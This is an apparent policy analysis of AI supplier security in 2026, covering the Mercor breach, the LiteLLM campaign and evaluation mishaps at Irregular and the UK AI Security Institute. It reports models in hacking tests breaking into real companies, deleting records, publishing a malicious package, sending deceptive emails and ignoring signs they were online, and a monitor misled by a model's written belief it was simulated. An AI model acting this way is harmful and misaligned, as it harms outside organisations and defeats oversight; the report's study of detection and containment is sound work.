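Mercor's other customers have mostly given it more work. It told investors that it expected annualised revenue of $2.8 billion by the end of 2026, according to 茄子. Foody's November post announcing the company's latest funding did not mention the breach. The growth suggests that Mercor's services would be expensive for labs to replace, even if Meta managed without them, but it doesn't show that a sudden closure would cripple the labs.

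### What the files would be worth to a rival

Kannegieter, who expects Chinese developers to seek data like Mercor's, also worries that labs will have less reason to pay for special datasets if rivals can get them for almost nothing. Kannegieter therefore wants the federal government to help protect data suppliers with threat intelligence, testing and incident response. The National Security Agency already offers security services to defence contractors, and the FBI advises companies on spotting infiltrators. Neither kind of help depends on making AI a critical infrastructure sector.

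WIRED, whose reporting brought Meta's pause to wide attention, was more cautious and called the data's value to a competitor unclear. Several things could reduce that value even if the files included a lot of the labs' material.

Instructions go out of date. If a lab writes them to stop one model from inventing court cases, they are of little use to a rival whose model has a different fault. Sample answers stay useful for longer, because a good legal memo can help train any model.

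A rival may also have a cheaper source of training material. A developer that trains on a finished model's answers, as Anthropic accuses three Chinese firms of doing, has less need for the rubrics that helped to make that model. Kannegieter notes that China also has its own companies that prepare specialist datasets.

Expert data costs little compared with what labs spend on computing power. Mercor paid its contractors roughly $550 million a year, while Meta alone expected capital spending of $115 billion to $135 billion in 2026. Stealing a full year of Mercor's expert work would therefore save a thief less than half of 1% of one lab's annual capital spending. Expert data may well improve a model more per dollar than chips do, in which case its cost understates its value. But stolen data would not relieve a developer's shortage of chips, and Kannegieter similarly argues that leaks make export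 controls on chips more important.

Nobody has publicly identified a buyer for the Mercor files. The theft probably gave someone a chance to save time and money, but there is no public evidence that it has changed any country's position in AI.

### The count of 2,500 organisations

Mercor called itself "one of thousands of companies" affected through LiteLLM. In August the security company CloudSEK published a "reconstructed exposure dataset" covering more than 2,500 companies and 434,000 pipelines. The dataset doesn't confirm Mercor's claim, because CloudSEK describes the pipelines only as potentially exposed, and The Hacker News' *Malicious LiteLLM Releases Tied to Trivy Hack May Have Exposed 2,100+ Organizations* (2026) warns that the totals are not a count of victims. CloudSEK would not say whether any of the organisations it named had disputed their inclusion.

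The larger number seems to be a count of files. eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* reports that Hudson Rock, another security company, found 433,909 files in an archive of stolen material. Of these, 118,829 were records copied from pipeline machines, and Hudson Rock linked those records to 2,488 business domains. Corgea (2026) cites a third analysis, by StepSecurity, which found 78,330 passwords, keys and other secrets from 2,186 organisations, an average of about 36 each.

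Working out who owned them is difficult. According to Infostealers, a site run by Hudson Rock, one file contained a programmer's email address that pointed to the radio company SiriusXM, but an accurate match required checking the rest of the file too.

LiteLLM was only one source of this data. SOCRadar describes the malicious LiteLLM's 40 minutes on PyPI as the last stage of a five-day collection that started with Trivy, so an organisation could be in the archive without having installed it. 2,500 is a reasonable estimate of how many organisations the whole campaign may have exposed, but it is too high as a count of LiteLLM victims.

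Far fewer cases are confirmed. The Hacker News lists Mercor, the security company Checkmarx, and the European Commission. The thieves took about 92 gigabytes of compressed data from the Commission's Amazon cloud account.

Some organisations named in the archive matter more to a country than Mercor does. TechRadar (2026) lists the German railway Deutsche Bahn, the London Stock Exchange Group and the defence companies Thales and Airbus U.S. Space & Defense. Thieves may have held some of their passwords, but there is no sign that trains stopped or the exchange closed as a result.

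### The breach against the legal standard

The 2001 definition depends on the effects of a system's "incapacity or destruction", so the damage from one theft does not determine whether a supplier qualifies. To apply the definition to Mercor, officials would have to consider what would happen if the company disappeared. The closest test so far is Meta's departure, and Meta kept operating. If every lab lost Mercor overnight, some models might come out late, and tens of thousands of experts would lose work. That would be a serious setback for the industry, but it is hard to call it debilitating for the country.

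Hospitals, banks and shops would stay open without Mercor. Its annualised billings of $2 billion are less than 0.01% of US economic output, although a small company can still be vital, as a water company is to the town it serves.

A leak could arguably count as "destruction" under the definition, which covers virtual assets, because publishing a trade secret destroys most of its value. But the same reasoning could also cover a soft-drink recipe. Anyone making this argument would still have to prove that the loss was debilitating, and nobody has yet shown that the Mercor theft put even one lab in serious difficulty.

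The defence industrial base is on the critical infrastructure list, and the armed forces' dependence on its factories for weapons and spare parts is enough to qualify it, whether or not its secrets leak. It looks like a better precedent for AI suppliers because the Pentagon's security rules for its contractors are largely about keeping secrets, but those rules come from the Pentagon's contracts. The government could protect AI suppliers' secrets in a similar way without declaring the suppliers critical infrastructure.

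The government acted on the wider campaign without any new designation. On 26 March, two days after the malicious LiteLLM release, CISA added the flaw behind the campaign to its public catalogue of vulnerabilities under active attack.

### Harm without an outage

The Mercor case fits poorly with a test designed for power stations, but supporters of designation can reply that the test is out of date. A country could lose a strategic advantage through many small leaks, none of them debilitating, and a government that judged each breach separately would never find one serious enough to act on. Suppose American labs are six months ahead of a rival and each major supplier leak saves the rival one week. Four such leaks a year would erase the lead in six and a half years if nothing else changed.

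This is a good argument for counting losses across the whole industry, which no single lab can do. Its weakness is that the one-week figure is an assumption. The true figure for Mercor could be close to zero if the files were mostly interview videos, or much more than a week if they included several labs' training methods. The labs' own progress also adds to the lead, while other leaks reduce it, because staff who change jobs take methods with them and rivals can study every released model.

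Corrupted training data is a more direct threat. Mercor's June statement covers whose information the breach affected, but not whether the intruder changed anything. Stolen logins often let a thief alter files as well as read them. In the same campaign, attackers used Checkmarx's stolen credentials to publish malicious software under its name. An intruder with similar access to a data supplier might edit rubrics or sample answers for several labs at once. Experiments suggest that a few hundred bad examples can be enough to affect a model.

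There is no evidence that anyone did this at Mercor, and customers that kept their work on their own platforms would have been harder to reach. An edited rubric would cause national harm only if a lab missed the change, the resulting flaw in the model survived later training and tests, and a vital service relied on the model in a situation where the flaw appeared. If each step independently had a one-in-ten chance, one edit in a thousand would cause such harm. The steps may not be independent, though, since a lab that misses the edit is probably more likely to miss the flaw as well.

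Poisoning still fits the legal definition better than theft does, because it could cause a bank's or a hospital's systems to fail. The vital system would then be the deployed model, or the hospital that depends on it. A government could require labs to test the data they buy without deciding whether the seller is also critical.

The campaign also included a program that wiped systems it identified as Iranian and installed a backdoor on all others, according to *How a Security Scanner Took Down the AI Supply Chain*, an analysis by the security company Dream. If the attackers had chosen different targets, the method that leaked Mercor's files could have shut down its servers, or a railway's. This is the clearest link between supplier breaches and outages, and it is a reason to protect widely used software such as Trivy and LiteLLM. It is little evidence that companies that recruit lawyers to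 write rubrics need the same protection.

### What evidence would settle it

Tampering is the easiest of these questions to investigate. Labs could compare the material Mercor delivered from 24 March onwards with copies that the experts or reviewers had kept, or have other experts recheck a sample. Even one deliberate change in material for several labs would greatly strengthen the case for binding rules. If the labs found no tampering, that would rule out the most alarming possibility about Mercor, though the result would apply only to this intruder.

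Labs could plant markers in their data to learn whether rivals use stolen copies. A lab might add a few invented facts, such as a court case that never happened, to the practice material it sends to suppliers, using different facts for each supplier and keeping them all out of its own models. If a rival's model later described the case, the lab would know that the material had leaked and which supplier had held it. The method would miss rivals who filtered out the markers or who only read the instructions to learn how the lab trains its models.

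Meta could say more than anyone about how easily a data supplier can be replaced. It knows how many projects stopped when it left Mercor, how long it took to restart them elsewhere and whether any model was delayed. Other labs could run an exercise planning for 90 days without their largest data supplier. An expected delay of two weeks would suggest that such suppliers are ordinary vendors. The case for designating them critical infrastructure would be much stronger if several labs expected to lose most of a year, or found that they all planned to move to the same replacement.

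Some of the evidence on lost secrets is already in the findings that Mercor gave to each customer, but each lab knows only about its own files. If the labs gave those findings to a government agency in confidence, the agency could work out for the first time what they had lost in total.

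## Can labs detect and contain failures at their suppliers?

Leaving supplier security to the labs makes sense only if a lab notices when a supplier's defences fail and can limit the damage. The best evidence comes from a fault in the test machines of Irregular, the company that tests models' hacking abilities. The fault affected four labs in 2026, and each has since given some account of what happened.

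### Test machines with an open connection

Irregular runs capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a simulated computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026), a test typically involves thousands of simulations and takes 48 to 72 hours. The models run with reduced safeguards, which is reasonably safe as long as they can't reach real computers.

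In some tests between January and July 2026, Irregular mistakenly left the machines connected to the internet, although the models had been told they had no access. At least one fictional target happened to share its name with a real company. Some models searched for their target online and entered real organisations' systems.

The fullest account is Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have had internet access and found six in which it had entered real systems. These made up three incidents, the earliest in April, and affected three organisations. In four runs, Claude attacked the same company and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, it published a malicious package on PyPI, the public software store that had also carried the corrupted LiteLLM.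 Fifteen real systems ran the package in the hour or so before PyPI's security software removed it.

Anthropic changed parts of this account in September. It had found a fourth incident, from January, which brought the total to seven runs. It added that the model had deleted records at the company it attacked four times, which the July account did not mention. It also withdrew its initial judgement that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models. After a closer look, it concluded that the models had tended to disregard considerable evidence that they were on the real internet. It still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the test machines had been cut off from the internet as intended.

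The other labs have published less. OpenAI (2026) reported that one of its models had broken into a real website with the same name as the fictional target. Irregular had found no effect beyond that site's data, though its audit was still under way. EconoTimes reported that an unreleased version of Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 got into another organisation's website in early July, read information there and changed the site's database. Sabin (2026) reported in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Google's Gemini entered systems at three companies in May and stopped each time it recognised that the company was real.

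The four labs' accounts add up to nine organisations if the January incident involved one. The true number may be lower, because the labs have not named the organisations and the same one could appear in two accounts.

There are two explanations for why the connection was open. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, told Bloomberg in November that the company had not configured its isolation controls for these tests, and mentioned time pressure. But Sabin cites a person familiar with the matter who said the labs and Irregular had never fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, so each side had its own idea of how the tests would run. Anthropic's July account uses both "misconfiguration" and "misunderstanding".

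The failure probably had two causes, a wrong setting and a misunderstanding between customer and supplier. A careful customer or supplier would normally find a wrong setting within days. This one lasted from January to July, so each side may well have assumed that the other was checking. A better checklist at Irregular would fix the setting, but fixing the misunderstanding would require the contract to name the party that must confirm the machines are sealed.

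### Who told whom, and when

Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, reported that Irregular told the four labs about the breaches in late July. Anthropic, however, says it informed Irregular. The two accounts are consistent when the events are put in chronological order.

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed an unrelated incident at Hugging Face. Anthropic began searching its own records on 23 July, stopped all its hacking tests that day and identified the first three incidents the next day. On 27 July it told Irregular and started contacting the three organisations. Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July, and later said that all the relevant labs had heard by the end of the month. So Anthropic alerted Irregular, which then seems to have alerted the other labs.

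Constantin also says the incidents happened in May, during the same tests. May is correct for Google, but Anthropic's incidents began in January and Meta's happened in July.

| Lab | When the intrusions happened | When the lab learned of them | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | January, and from April | 24 July, from its own records; August for the January case | 30 July; 9 September for the January case |
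| OpenAI | Not public | 29 July, from Irregular | 4 August |
| Meta | Early July | Late July, by Irregular's account | 5 August |
| Google | May | Late July, by Irregular's account | 18 September |

Anthropic and OpenAI each went public six days after learning of their first incidents, and Meta took about a week. Google took about seven weeks, and confirmed its incidents only after the Wall Street Journal approached it. According to Bot Mutiny's *Google Gemini Got Into 3 Real Companies' Sites in a Test* (2026), Google had not gone public because it regarded the episode as "mistaken identity" and not as misalignment (a model pursuing something its developer did not intend). Google had told the affected companies and probably had no legal duty to tell anyone else, since nobody was hurt and the state AI laws require reports of only a few kinds of incident.

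Google's reason applies to Gemini's behaviour but not to Irregular's mistake. Even if Gemini did nothing wrong, other organisations that used Irregular or ran similar tests had an interest in knowing that Irregular's machines had been online in May.

They could not have learned it from Irregular either. On 7 August, Martin asked the firm whether any clients besides Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had been affected (*Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, 2026). A spokesperson replied that the investigation was continuing and they could not go into details. If Irregular had told every relevant lab in late July, it already knew about Google. It may have owed Google confidentiality, as suppliers usually do to their customers, but as a result the public count stayed at three labs for another six weeks.

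Anthropic stopped its own tests on a Thursday, but Irregular did not hear about the open connection until the following Monday, 27 July. If Irregular was running tests for other labs that weekend, their models may have had internet access too. Anthropic was presumably confirming its findings, and it was quick by industry standards. But a lab that suspects a fault in shared machines could warn the supplier within an hour and confirm the details later.

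### Hugging Face and the UK institute

Press coverage often groups the Irregular incidents with two others from the same summer, which had different causes.

OpenAI itself ran the test that led to the Hugging Face incident, so the incident did not begin at a supplier. OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated environment, whereas the models at Irregular were not isolated. The Hugging Face case shows that isolating a test machine is harder than it looks, but it is not evidence of how well labs monitor their suppliers.

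The other incident did happen at an outside tester, the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given the models internet access so they could download tools, as a human attacker would. The institute told the models which systems they could attack, but did not specify what they could do online. OpenAI reports that the institute found 19 events in which models went beyond the test, two of them involving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest another lab's model. Martin describes how Anthropic's Mythos 5 planted malicious code in a real software project and sent deceptive emails to its developers.

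These tests began on 25 July. On 28 July the institute's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. That was far faster than at Irregular, where months passed. The institute was slower to tell its partner, OpenAI, which heard about the events only on 3 August.

UK AISI then paused its highest-risk hacking tests, tightened its controls on internet access and added real-time monitoring, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It was ready to resume most testing around the start of October. So a government body with expert staff can also set up a test badly. Unlike Irregular and the labs, it had monitoring that worked during the test. But one case on each side is weak evidence that public and private testers differ in general, particularly as a burst of data leaving the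 network may have been easier to spot than a few visits to a website.

### Records that nobody had searched

When a supplier such as Mercor holds a lab's files, the lab has to rely on the supplier's logs. Anthropic was better placed with Irregular because it had transcripts of the tests, including what each model wrote and did. Evidence of the first known intrusion had existed since January, but Anthropic did not find it for about seven months because it had not searched the right transcripts.

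Anthropic explains that it monitored some high-risk tests live, but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Sampling is a poor way to find something this rare. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. If a lab reviews a fraction *s* of its runs, chosen at random, the chance that at least one of the six is among them is

1 − (1 − *s*)^6.

A 1% sample would include at least one of the six about 6% of the time, and a 10% sample about 47% of the time. For a 95% chance of including one, the lab would need to review roughly 39% of all runs, or about 55,000 transcripts. The reviewer would also have to recognise the intrusion in a transcript where breaking into computers was the assigned task.

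Looking for the open connection would have been much easier than looking for what the models did with it. The connection was probably open in many runs in which nothing bad happened. A technician or a short program could have tried to load a web page from the machine before each test, and a single success would have exposed the fault. In its July account, Anthropic lists careful checks of every route to the internet among the measures that would have helped, along with live monitoring and more thorough reviews of transcripts and network logs on both sides.

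Anthropic says it had been relying largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. If the configuration was wrong, the only other barrier between the model and the internet was a sentence in the prompt. *Securing AI testing environments*, guidance that the Australian government published on 12 November, warns against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. It also advises testers to use credentials that expire quickly and to rehearse an emergency shutdown.

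Anthropic's fast first search missed a set of transcripts in which models had also been online. Anthropic found them in August while collecting material for METR, which it had asked to investigate independently. They included the January incident. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many that had nothing to do with hacking. It first looked for signs of internet access, such as public addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

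That search was impressive, and few outside bodies could have carried it out. But the fourth incident came to light only through an outside inquiry, or at least the preparations for one.

Using models to check other models also calls for some caution. Anthropic tested its newer monitors on the earlier incidents. Live monitors that block dangerous actions caught the behaviour reliably, but a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the PyPI incident. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, which led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. A plain record of network traffic avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on what the model writes about its situation.

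### One supplier with four large customers

In these incidents, one shared supplier exposed several labs at once. Martin quotes Irregular's description of the first three labs' cases as "the exact same evaluation-environment issue", and the company later confirmed that Google's was part of the same issue. Four of the richest technology companies in the world were relying on Irregular to isolate their unreleased models correctly, and it had about 50 employees in September, according to Globes' *Israel’s Irregular at center of tech giants’ hacking storm* (2026).

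Constantin argues that the failures reflect poor supplier management rather than what models can do, because they came from one badly configured test environment and not from four labs separately losing control of their models. This is mostly right about the cause, but the damage also depended on the models, since some stopped when they recognised that a company was real and others carried on. A lab therefore can't treat a supplier's mistake as entirely the supplier's problem.

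Sharing a supplier also had an advantage that arguments about concentration tend to omit: any one of the four labs could have discovered the fault for all of them. Suppose each lab independently had a 20% chance of noticing it in a given six months. The chance that at least one would notice is 1 − 0.8^4, or about 59%. If the labs had used four different evaluators with the same fault, each lab's chance of learning about its own evaluator's fault would have stayed at 20%.

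The advantage disappears if either the lab that notices a failure or the supplier keeps quiet. In July, Anthropic told Irregular on a Monday and Irregular told OpenAI that Wednesday, although no state AI law required either to do so. But the warning went only to Irregular's customers. If another evaluator had made the same mistake, its clients would have had to learn about the danger from the news, as Anthropic did after the Hugging Face incident.

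The labs have not punished Irregular for the failure. Its co-founder Omer Nevo told Globes that the company had lost no clients and that its relationships with them had become stronger. He said this before Google's incidents became public, and he has an obvious interest in saying it, but the labs have not publicly contradicted him. They may expect a supplier to be careful for a while after an embarrassing mistake. They may also lack alternatives, because few firms can test a new model's hacking abilities in three days. Most of Mercor's customers also stayed after its breach.

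Irregular has promised a white paper on how to contain such tests safely. It first mentioned the paper in August and had not announced a publication date by 3 November.

The labs also differ in how much responsibility they accept. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Willison, 2026) quotes a Meta spokesperson who attributed the incident to "a misconfiguration by Irregular". Anthropic wrote that it was approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible. Politicians have leaned towards holding the lab responsible. In August, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) published a letter questioning Meta about its own containment, its ability to detect anomalies and how it decides to reduce a model's safeguards. According to SiliconANGLE, Meta released a newer model, Muse Spark 1.2, while it was still investigating.

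### A borrowed login and a guessed address

In the Irregular incidents, a supplier's mistake let models out. Bloomberg reported that in April 2026 an unauthorised group had reached Anthropic's restricted model, Claude Mythos Preview, apparently through a weakness at a supplier. The group reportedly used a contractor's access to the supplier's environment and guessed the model's online address, partly using information from the Mercor leak.

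All of these details come from that one report. Other outlets repeated them, but that does not corroborate them. In a narrower statement, Anthropic said that nothing beyond the supplier's environment was affected.

If Anthropic's account is right, nobody got from the supplier into Anthropic's systems, including those that store the weights. That is an important success, but it is only partly reassuring, because the group could use the model from the supplier's environment without going any further.

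The reported link to Mercor would be the most troubling part, if it is true. Mercor's customers were checking which of their files the thieves had taken, and a list of internal names or address formats would have looked fairly harmless. Combined with a login from a different supplier, such a list could help someone find an unreleased model. A lab that assesses each supplier separately would miss this risk, because neither supplier's failure was enough by itself.

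A lab can guard against this kind of access without keeping model addresses secret. It can restrict each contractor's account to named models, so that someone who correctly guesses another model's address is still refused. It can also raise an alarm when an account requests a model outside its usual work. It is not public whether Anthropic had such controls in place, or whether it noticed the group before Bloomberg asked about it. Whether it noticed matters a great deal for how far labs can be trusted to detect this kind of access.

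### Open documents, stolen contact details and a hosting company

In June 2025, Business Insider reported that Scale AI kept instructions for customers' projects in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. The publication's reporters read thousands of pages about work for Google, Meta and xAI, including manuals marked confidential. Scale turned off public sharing and said it would investigate.

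Anyone with the link could open the documents, so there was no intrusion for monitoring software to detect. A lab could have found the problem by opening one of the links in a private browser window. Some labs may have known and not minded, because public links are convenient when thousands of temporary workers need the same manual. Strangers with the right link could also edit some of the documents, so someone could have changed the instructions that raters followed. That would be an easy way to corrupt training data, though there is no sign that anyone did it.

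The second case went better. In November 2025 Mixpanel, an analytics provider, discovered that an attacker had copied some of its data. It told OpenAI that it was investigating, and on 25 November, 16 days after the discovery, it gave OpenAI the affected records. OpenAI announced the incident the next day. The attacker had obtained names, email addresses and approximate locations of people who used OpenAI's API, which would help someone write convincing fraudulent emails. Mixpanel did not hold passwords, API keys or conversations. OpenAI stopped using the company and said it would review the security of its other suppliers.

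OpenAI could do little to detect a theft from Mixpanel's servers, but it had limited the damage in advance by restricting what data it sent there. This is probably the most dependable form of containment a lab has, though it works only for suppliers that can do their job with harmless data. It doesn't work for evaluators, who need the model, or annotators, who need the instructions.

Companies that host models for others have to see customers' questions and the models' answers in usable form, as cloud providers do. One such company, Fireworks AI, which runs models on its own computing capacity for business customers, had a breach in October 2026. After a breach, a customer can cancel its keys and, if the model's weights are public, move to another host within days, but it can't take back any conversations an intruder has already read.

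### Quick repairs and late discoveries

| Case | Who brought it to light | Time until discovery | What limited the damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular, 2026 | Anthropic, after OpenAI disclosed an unrelated incident | About six months after the first known intrusion | Some models stopped when they recognised a real target |
| UK AI Security Institute, 2026 | The institute's own monitoring | Three days | Staff stopped the tests within about an hour |
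| Mythos Preview, 2026 | Bloomberg, as far as is public | Unknown | The supplier's environment was apparently separate from Anthropic's systems |
| Scale AI, 2025 | Business Insider | Unknown | Nothing, until Scale turned off public sharing |
| Mixpanel, 2025 | Mixpanel | Unknown; OpenAI received the records 16 days later | Mixpanel held only contact and usage details |

Supporters of private control can point to how well the labs responded once they knew about the failures. Anthropic identified three incidents within a day of starting to look, and Irregular called OpenAI six days after Anthropic's first search. Irregular fixed the fault the day it learned of it, if that is what Lahav meant by "that day". Three of the four labs told the public within about a week, in more detail than a regulator's form would probably have required. Anthropic later published a long account of its own models'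 failings, and set new conditions for its outside testers within about a month.

The evidence on detection is less encouraging. No lab in these five cases is publicly known to have discovered a supplier's failure through routine checks on that supplier. The first public sign of the Mercor theft was a claim by the thieves. If OpenAI had kept quiet about Hugging Face, Irregular's machines might have stayed online through the autumn, running more capable models.

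The sample is biased, though, because a supplier's fault that a lab finds in a routine audit and fixes quickly never reaches the newspapers. There could be dozens of these for every public failure. Google's case shows how easily even an intrusion into three outside companies can stay private. The public record therefore makes labs look worse at detection than they are, and nobody outside the labs can estimate by how much.

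Even allowing for that, four labs missed an open internet connection for six months, which is a long time. Finding it required no secret intelligence or advanced software, so missing it is a worse sign for private control than missing a fault that was hard to find. But the labs and Irregular repaired the fault without help, and a yearly inspection might not have found it sooner, since the inspector could have checked a different machine or come before January.

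The cases support a duty to pass on warnings more strongly than they support a government takeover of testing. The labs had the skill to fix what they found, but nobody was responsible for making sure that every organisation with a similar setup heard about the fault, including those that neither Irregular nor Google had a commercial reason to tell.

### What METR could find, and how to test the labs

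METR's inquiry should add the most information. Anthropic has agreed to give METR transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to let employees share confidential information with it. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it. METR does not appear to have published any findings by late November.

A second, independent search can help estimate how many incidents both searches have missed. Suppose Anthropic already has a list of four incidents, and METR also finds four, two of which are on that list. METR would then have found half of Anthropic's list, which suggests that its search finds about half of all incidents. Its four finds would point to roughly eight incidents in total, about two of which neither search had found. If METR instead finds the same four and no others, there are probably few left. The method assumes that the two searches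 are independent, so METR would have to avoid relying on Anthropic's filters. Even then, it would miss incidents that left no trace in any transcript.

Irregular and its clients could publish the parts of their contracts on isolation. If a contract required Irregular to seal the machines and the lab to verify it, both ignored a clear rule, and another rule might not help much. If no contract mentioned isolation, a simple clause could prevent the next case. Google could say exactly when it heard from Irregular, and Anthropic could say whether it had spotted the group using Mythos Preview before a reporter called.

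Labs could also test directly how well they detect failures at their suppliers. With a supplier's agreement, a lab's managers could open the internet connection on a test machine that has no model on it, without warning the team responsible for noticing, and time how long the alarm took. Twenty such drills across different suppliers would cost little. Even a perfect score would leave some doubt, because a team that misses 14% of faults would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of catching all 20. But if the typical alarm came within an hour, the case for leaving detection to the labs would be far stronger than it looks after Irregular. If the managers had to point out the fault themselves in several of the drills, few people would still want to rely on the labs alone.

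## Would mandatory rules work, and what would they cost independent testing?

Labs have been slow to notice failures at their suppliers, but mandatory rules may not do better, since security rules in other industries have a mixed record. Mandatory rules could also do some harm in AI, because the evaluators who look for faults in labs' models are suppliers too. If a rule makes it riskier for labs to share access, outsiders may test the models less.

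### What happened under other industries' rules

In the RAND study, Mitch and colleagues based their four proposed ways to govern lab security on existing American schemes. They compared seven, which protect nuclear plants, chemical plants, the power grid, health records, payment cards, classified information and unclassified defence information. They also drew on FedRAMP, which approves cloud services for federal agencies. They picked schemes that differ in who runs them, what they protect and whether companies have to join, and examined where each came from, what it requires and how it gets companies to comply.

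They concluded that a scheme needs security requirements, a way to verify that companies meet them, a means of enforcement, and an overseer with enough authority, staff and expertise. Schemes that were weak in any of these tended to have less compliance and more gaps.

NERC, the industry body that ran standards for the power grid, at first had no authority to enforce them. The voluntary standards grew out of a 1965 power failure that affected more than 30 million people, and some companies did not fully follow them. NERC asked for stronger powers, and Congress let it penalise companies from 2005, two years after the grid's largest blackout. A voluntary code that labs agreed for their suppliers could run into the same problem.

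Oversight bodies can also have authority but too few staff. More than a million organisations must follow HIPAA, the federal rules on health records. The number of investigators fell by 30% between 2010 and 2023, and at one point there were 60, or about one for every 17,000 organisations. FedRAMP approvals took so long that some agencies used unapproved services. An AI regulator would have an easier task because it would oversee far fewer companies.

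Requirements go out of date. The Department of Homeland Security left its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants unchanged for more than a decade, and some plants found that it no longer applied to them. Congress then let the chemical security programme's legal authority expire in 2023. Data suppliers change how they work much faster than chemical plants do, so rules for them would need revising more often.

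Interviewees disagreed about how detailed requirements should be. One security manager found the precise rules for classified information easy to understand and follow, while others said precise rules were too rigid or encouraged box-ticking. Mitch and colleagues give the example of a university building that stores dangerous chemicals, where controlling who enters the building makes more sense than fencing the campus. Some schemes set exact rules for basics such as access controls and allow more freedom elsewhere. This mix would probably suit suppliers too, because an auditor can easily check whether a supplier uses fixed versions of its software libraries, but there is no single right way to spot a dishonest annotator.

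The evidence on verification is the most useful for AI suppliers. In HIPAA's early years, the health department relied mainly on organisations to assess themselves. When it began auditing a sample, it found that many lacked basic safeguards. In 2019, the Pentagon audited contractors that had vouched for their own security. It found that some did not require a second proof of identity besides a password (multifactor authentication), and that others handled software flaws or sensitive information badly.

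These results are strong evidence against relying on a supplier's word, but weaker evidence for audits, because they don't measure how much security improved once someone checked. The Pentagon only began phasing in outside assessments in November 2026, and the EU's rules for banks and their technology suppliers have applied for less than two years, so it is early to expect either to show a clear effect on breaches.

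Audits can also fail. Independent researchers tested the scanning tools used to help certify companies under the payment card rules and found that some missed known vulnerabilities. As a result, companies with serious weaknesses had received certificates.

Regulators rarely use their harshest penalties. They usually give a company time to fix the problem and save fines for serious or repeated failures. Whether a company complies therefore depends largely on what it could lose besides a fine. A nuclear plant cannot run without its licence, but a company that finds the rules on classified information too burdensome can give up that work. Data suppliers would take a rule more seriously if labs could buy only from those that complied.

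### How far the comparison goes

Mitch and colleagues could not say which approach produces the best security, because few organisations publish data on how secure they are. Most of their evidence concerns compliance rather than security. Their 17 interviews, held between January and March 2025, included relatively few people then working at labs. Some federal experts were reluctant to take part because a new administration was just arriving.

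The rules for nuclear and chemical plants are a poor model for regulating data suppliers. An inspector can walk around a plant, but a data supplier's work may be on thousands of home laptops, and anyone can copy it without taking the original. Regulators would also know about an explosion, while the theft of a lab's instructions can stay secret for years. And a lab could move its annotation work in-house or to another country, whereas a country can't easily import the output of a nuclear plant it has closed.

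RAND's comparison includes some closer matches for AI suppliers than nuclear rules, such as the payment card industry's security scheme. RAND gives three reasons why governments or industries create such schemes: one careless member can endanger everyone, a failure could be catastrophic, or outsiders hold sensitive data. Nuclear rules address the risk of catastrophe. AI suppliers, like shops that handle payment cards, mostly pose the risks of careless members and exposed data. The payment card industry set up its own scheme after widespread fraud, without waiting for a law.

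The comparison with payment cards is imperfect because card theft is easier to detect. Stolen card numbers soon lead to fraudulent charges, which customers notice and banks can trace to the shop where the numbers were stolen. If a rival trains on a lab's stolen rubrics, the lab may never find out. An overseer of AI suppliers would therefore get little warning that its rules weren't working, and would have to test suppliers' defences directly.

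### Four measures against three incidents

The table estimates what four measures would have done in three supplier incidents in 2026. The estimates are inferences from public information about each case, not findings by RAND or anyone else. They assume each measure was already in force and the companies followed it.

| Measure | Mercor: stolen files | Irregular: test machines online | Mythos Preview: unauthorised use |
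|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Only disclosed it, with more detail for the labs | Only disclosed it, but sooner in Google's case | Only disclosed it, if someone had noticed |
| Minimum controls passed down by contract | Probably prevented it, by fixing software versions | Probably prevented it, by requiring a connection test before each run | Might have prevented it, if the contractor was not involved |
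| Independent audits | Might have prevented it, by finding that versions were not fixed | Might have shortened it | Probably nothing, unless the auditor checked the right account |
| The lab's own checks | Probably nothing, since labs could not see Mercor's servers | Probably shortened it to days | Probably prevented it, by limiting each account to named models |

A reporting duty cannot stop a failure that nobody has noticed. Mercor confirmed its breach the day after the thieves announced it, so a 72-hour deadline would hardly have sped up the confirmation. Reports are more useful to the next victim. Attackers corrupted the security scanner Trivy about five days before they used LiteLLM to spread their malware. If an early victim had noticed and warned Trivy's other users, LiteLLM's maintainers might have changed their passwords in time.

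Minimum controls do best in the table. The corrupted LiteLLM release was available for about 40 minutes, so a company that had locked its software to specific versions would have been safe unless someone updated by hand during that time. At Irregular, a short program that tried to load a web page would have shown that the machines were online, as long as the contract said who had to run it. The Mythos case is harder to judge because the details come from a single press report. Requiring a second factor at login would have stopped a stranger with a stolen password, but not someone the contractor had lent the account to.

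The connection at Irregular was open for roughly half a year, so a yearly audit on a random date would have had about a 50% chance of falling in that period. If the auditor had examined half of the test set-ups, the chance of finding the fault would have been about 25%. Even an audit that found it would, on average, have come about three months after the connection opened.

Audits matter more for making suppliers follow the other rules. As an illustration, suppose the required controls stop 80% of break-ins at suppliers that use them. If only half of all suppliers use them without audits, the controls stop 40% of break-ins overall. If audits raise that share to 90%, they stop 72%.

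A lab's own checks work best when the lab runs the model or keeps the records. Anthropic already had transcripts of its tests at Irregular, so it could have found the incidents months earlier.

The right requirements are easier to identify now than they were before the incidents. A rule written in 2025 would probably have included fixed versions and second login factors, which were already standard advice. It might well have left out the connection test, which Anthropic required of its outside testers only after the incidents. A rule that exempted small companies might also not have covered Irregular, which had about 50 employees.

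### Why evaluators need so much access

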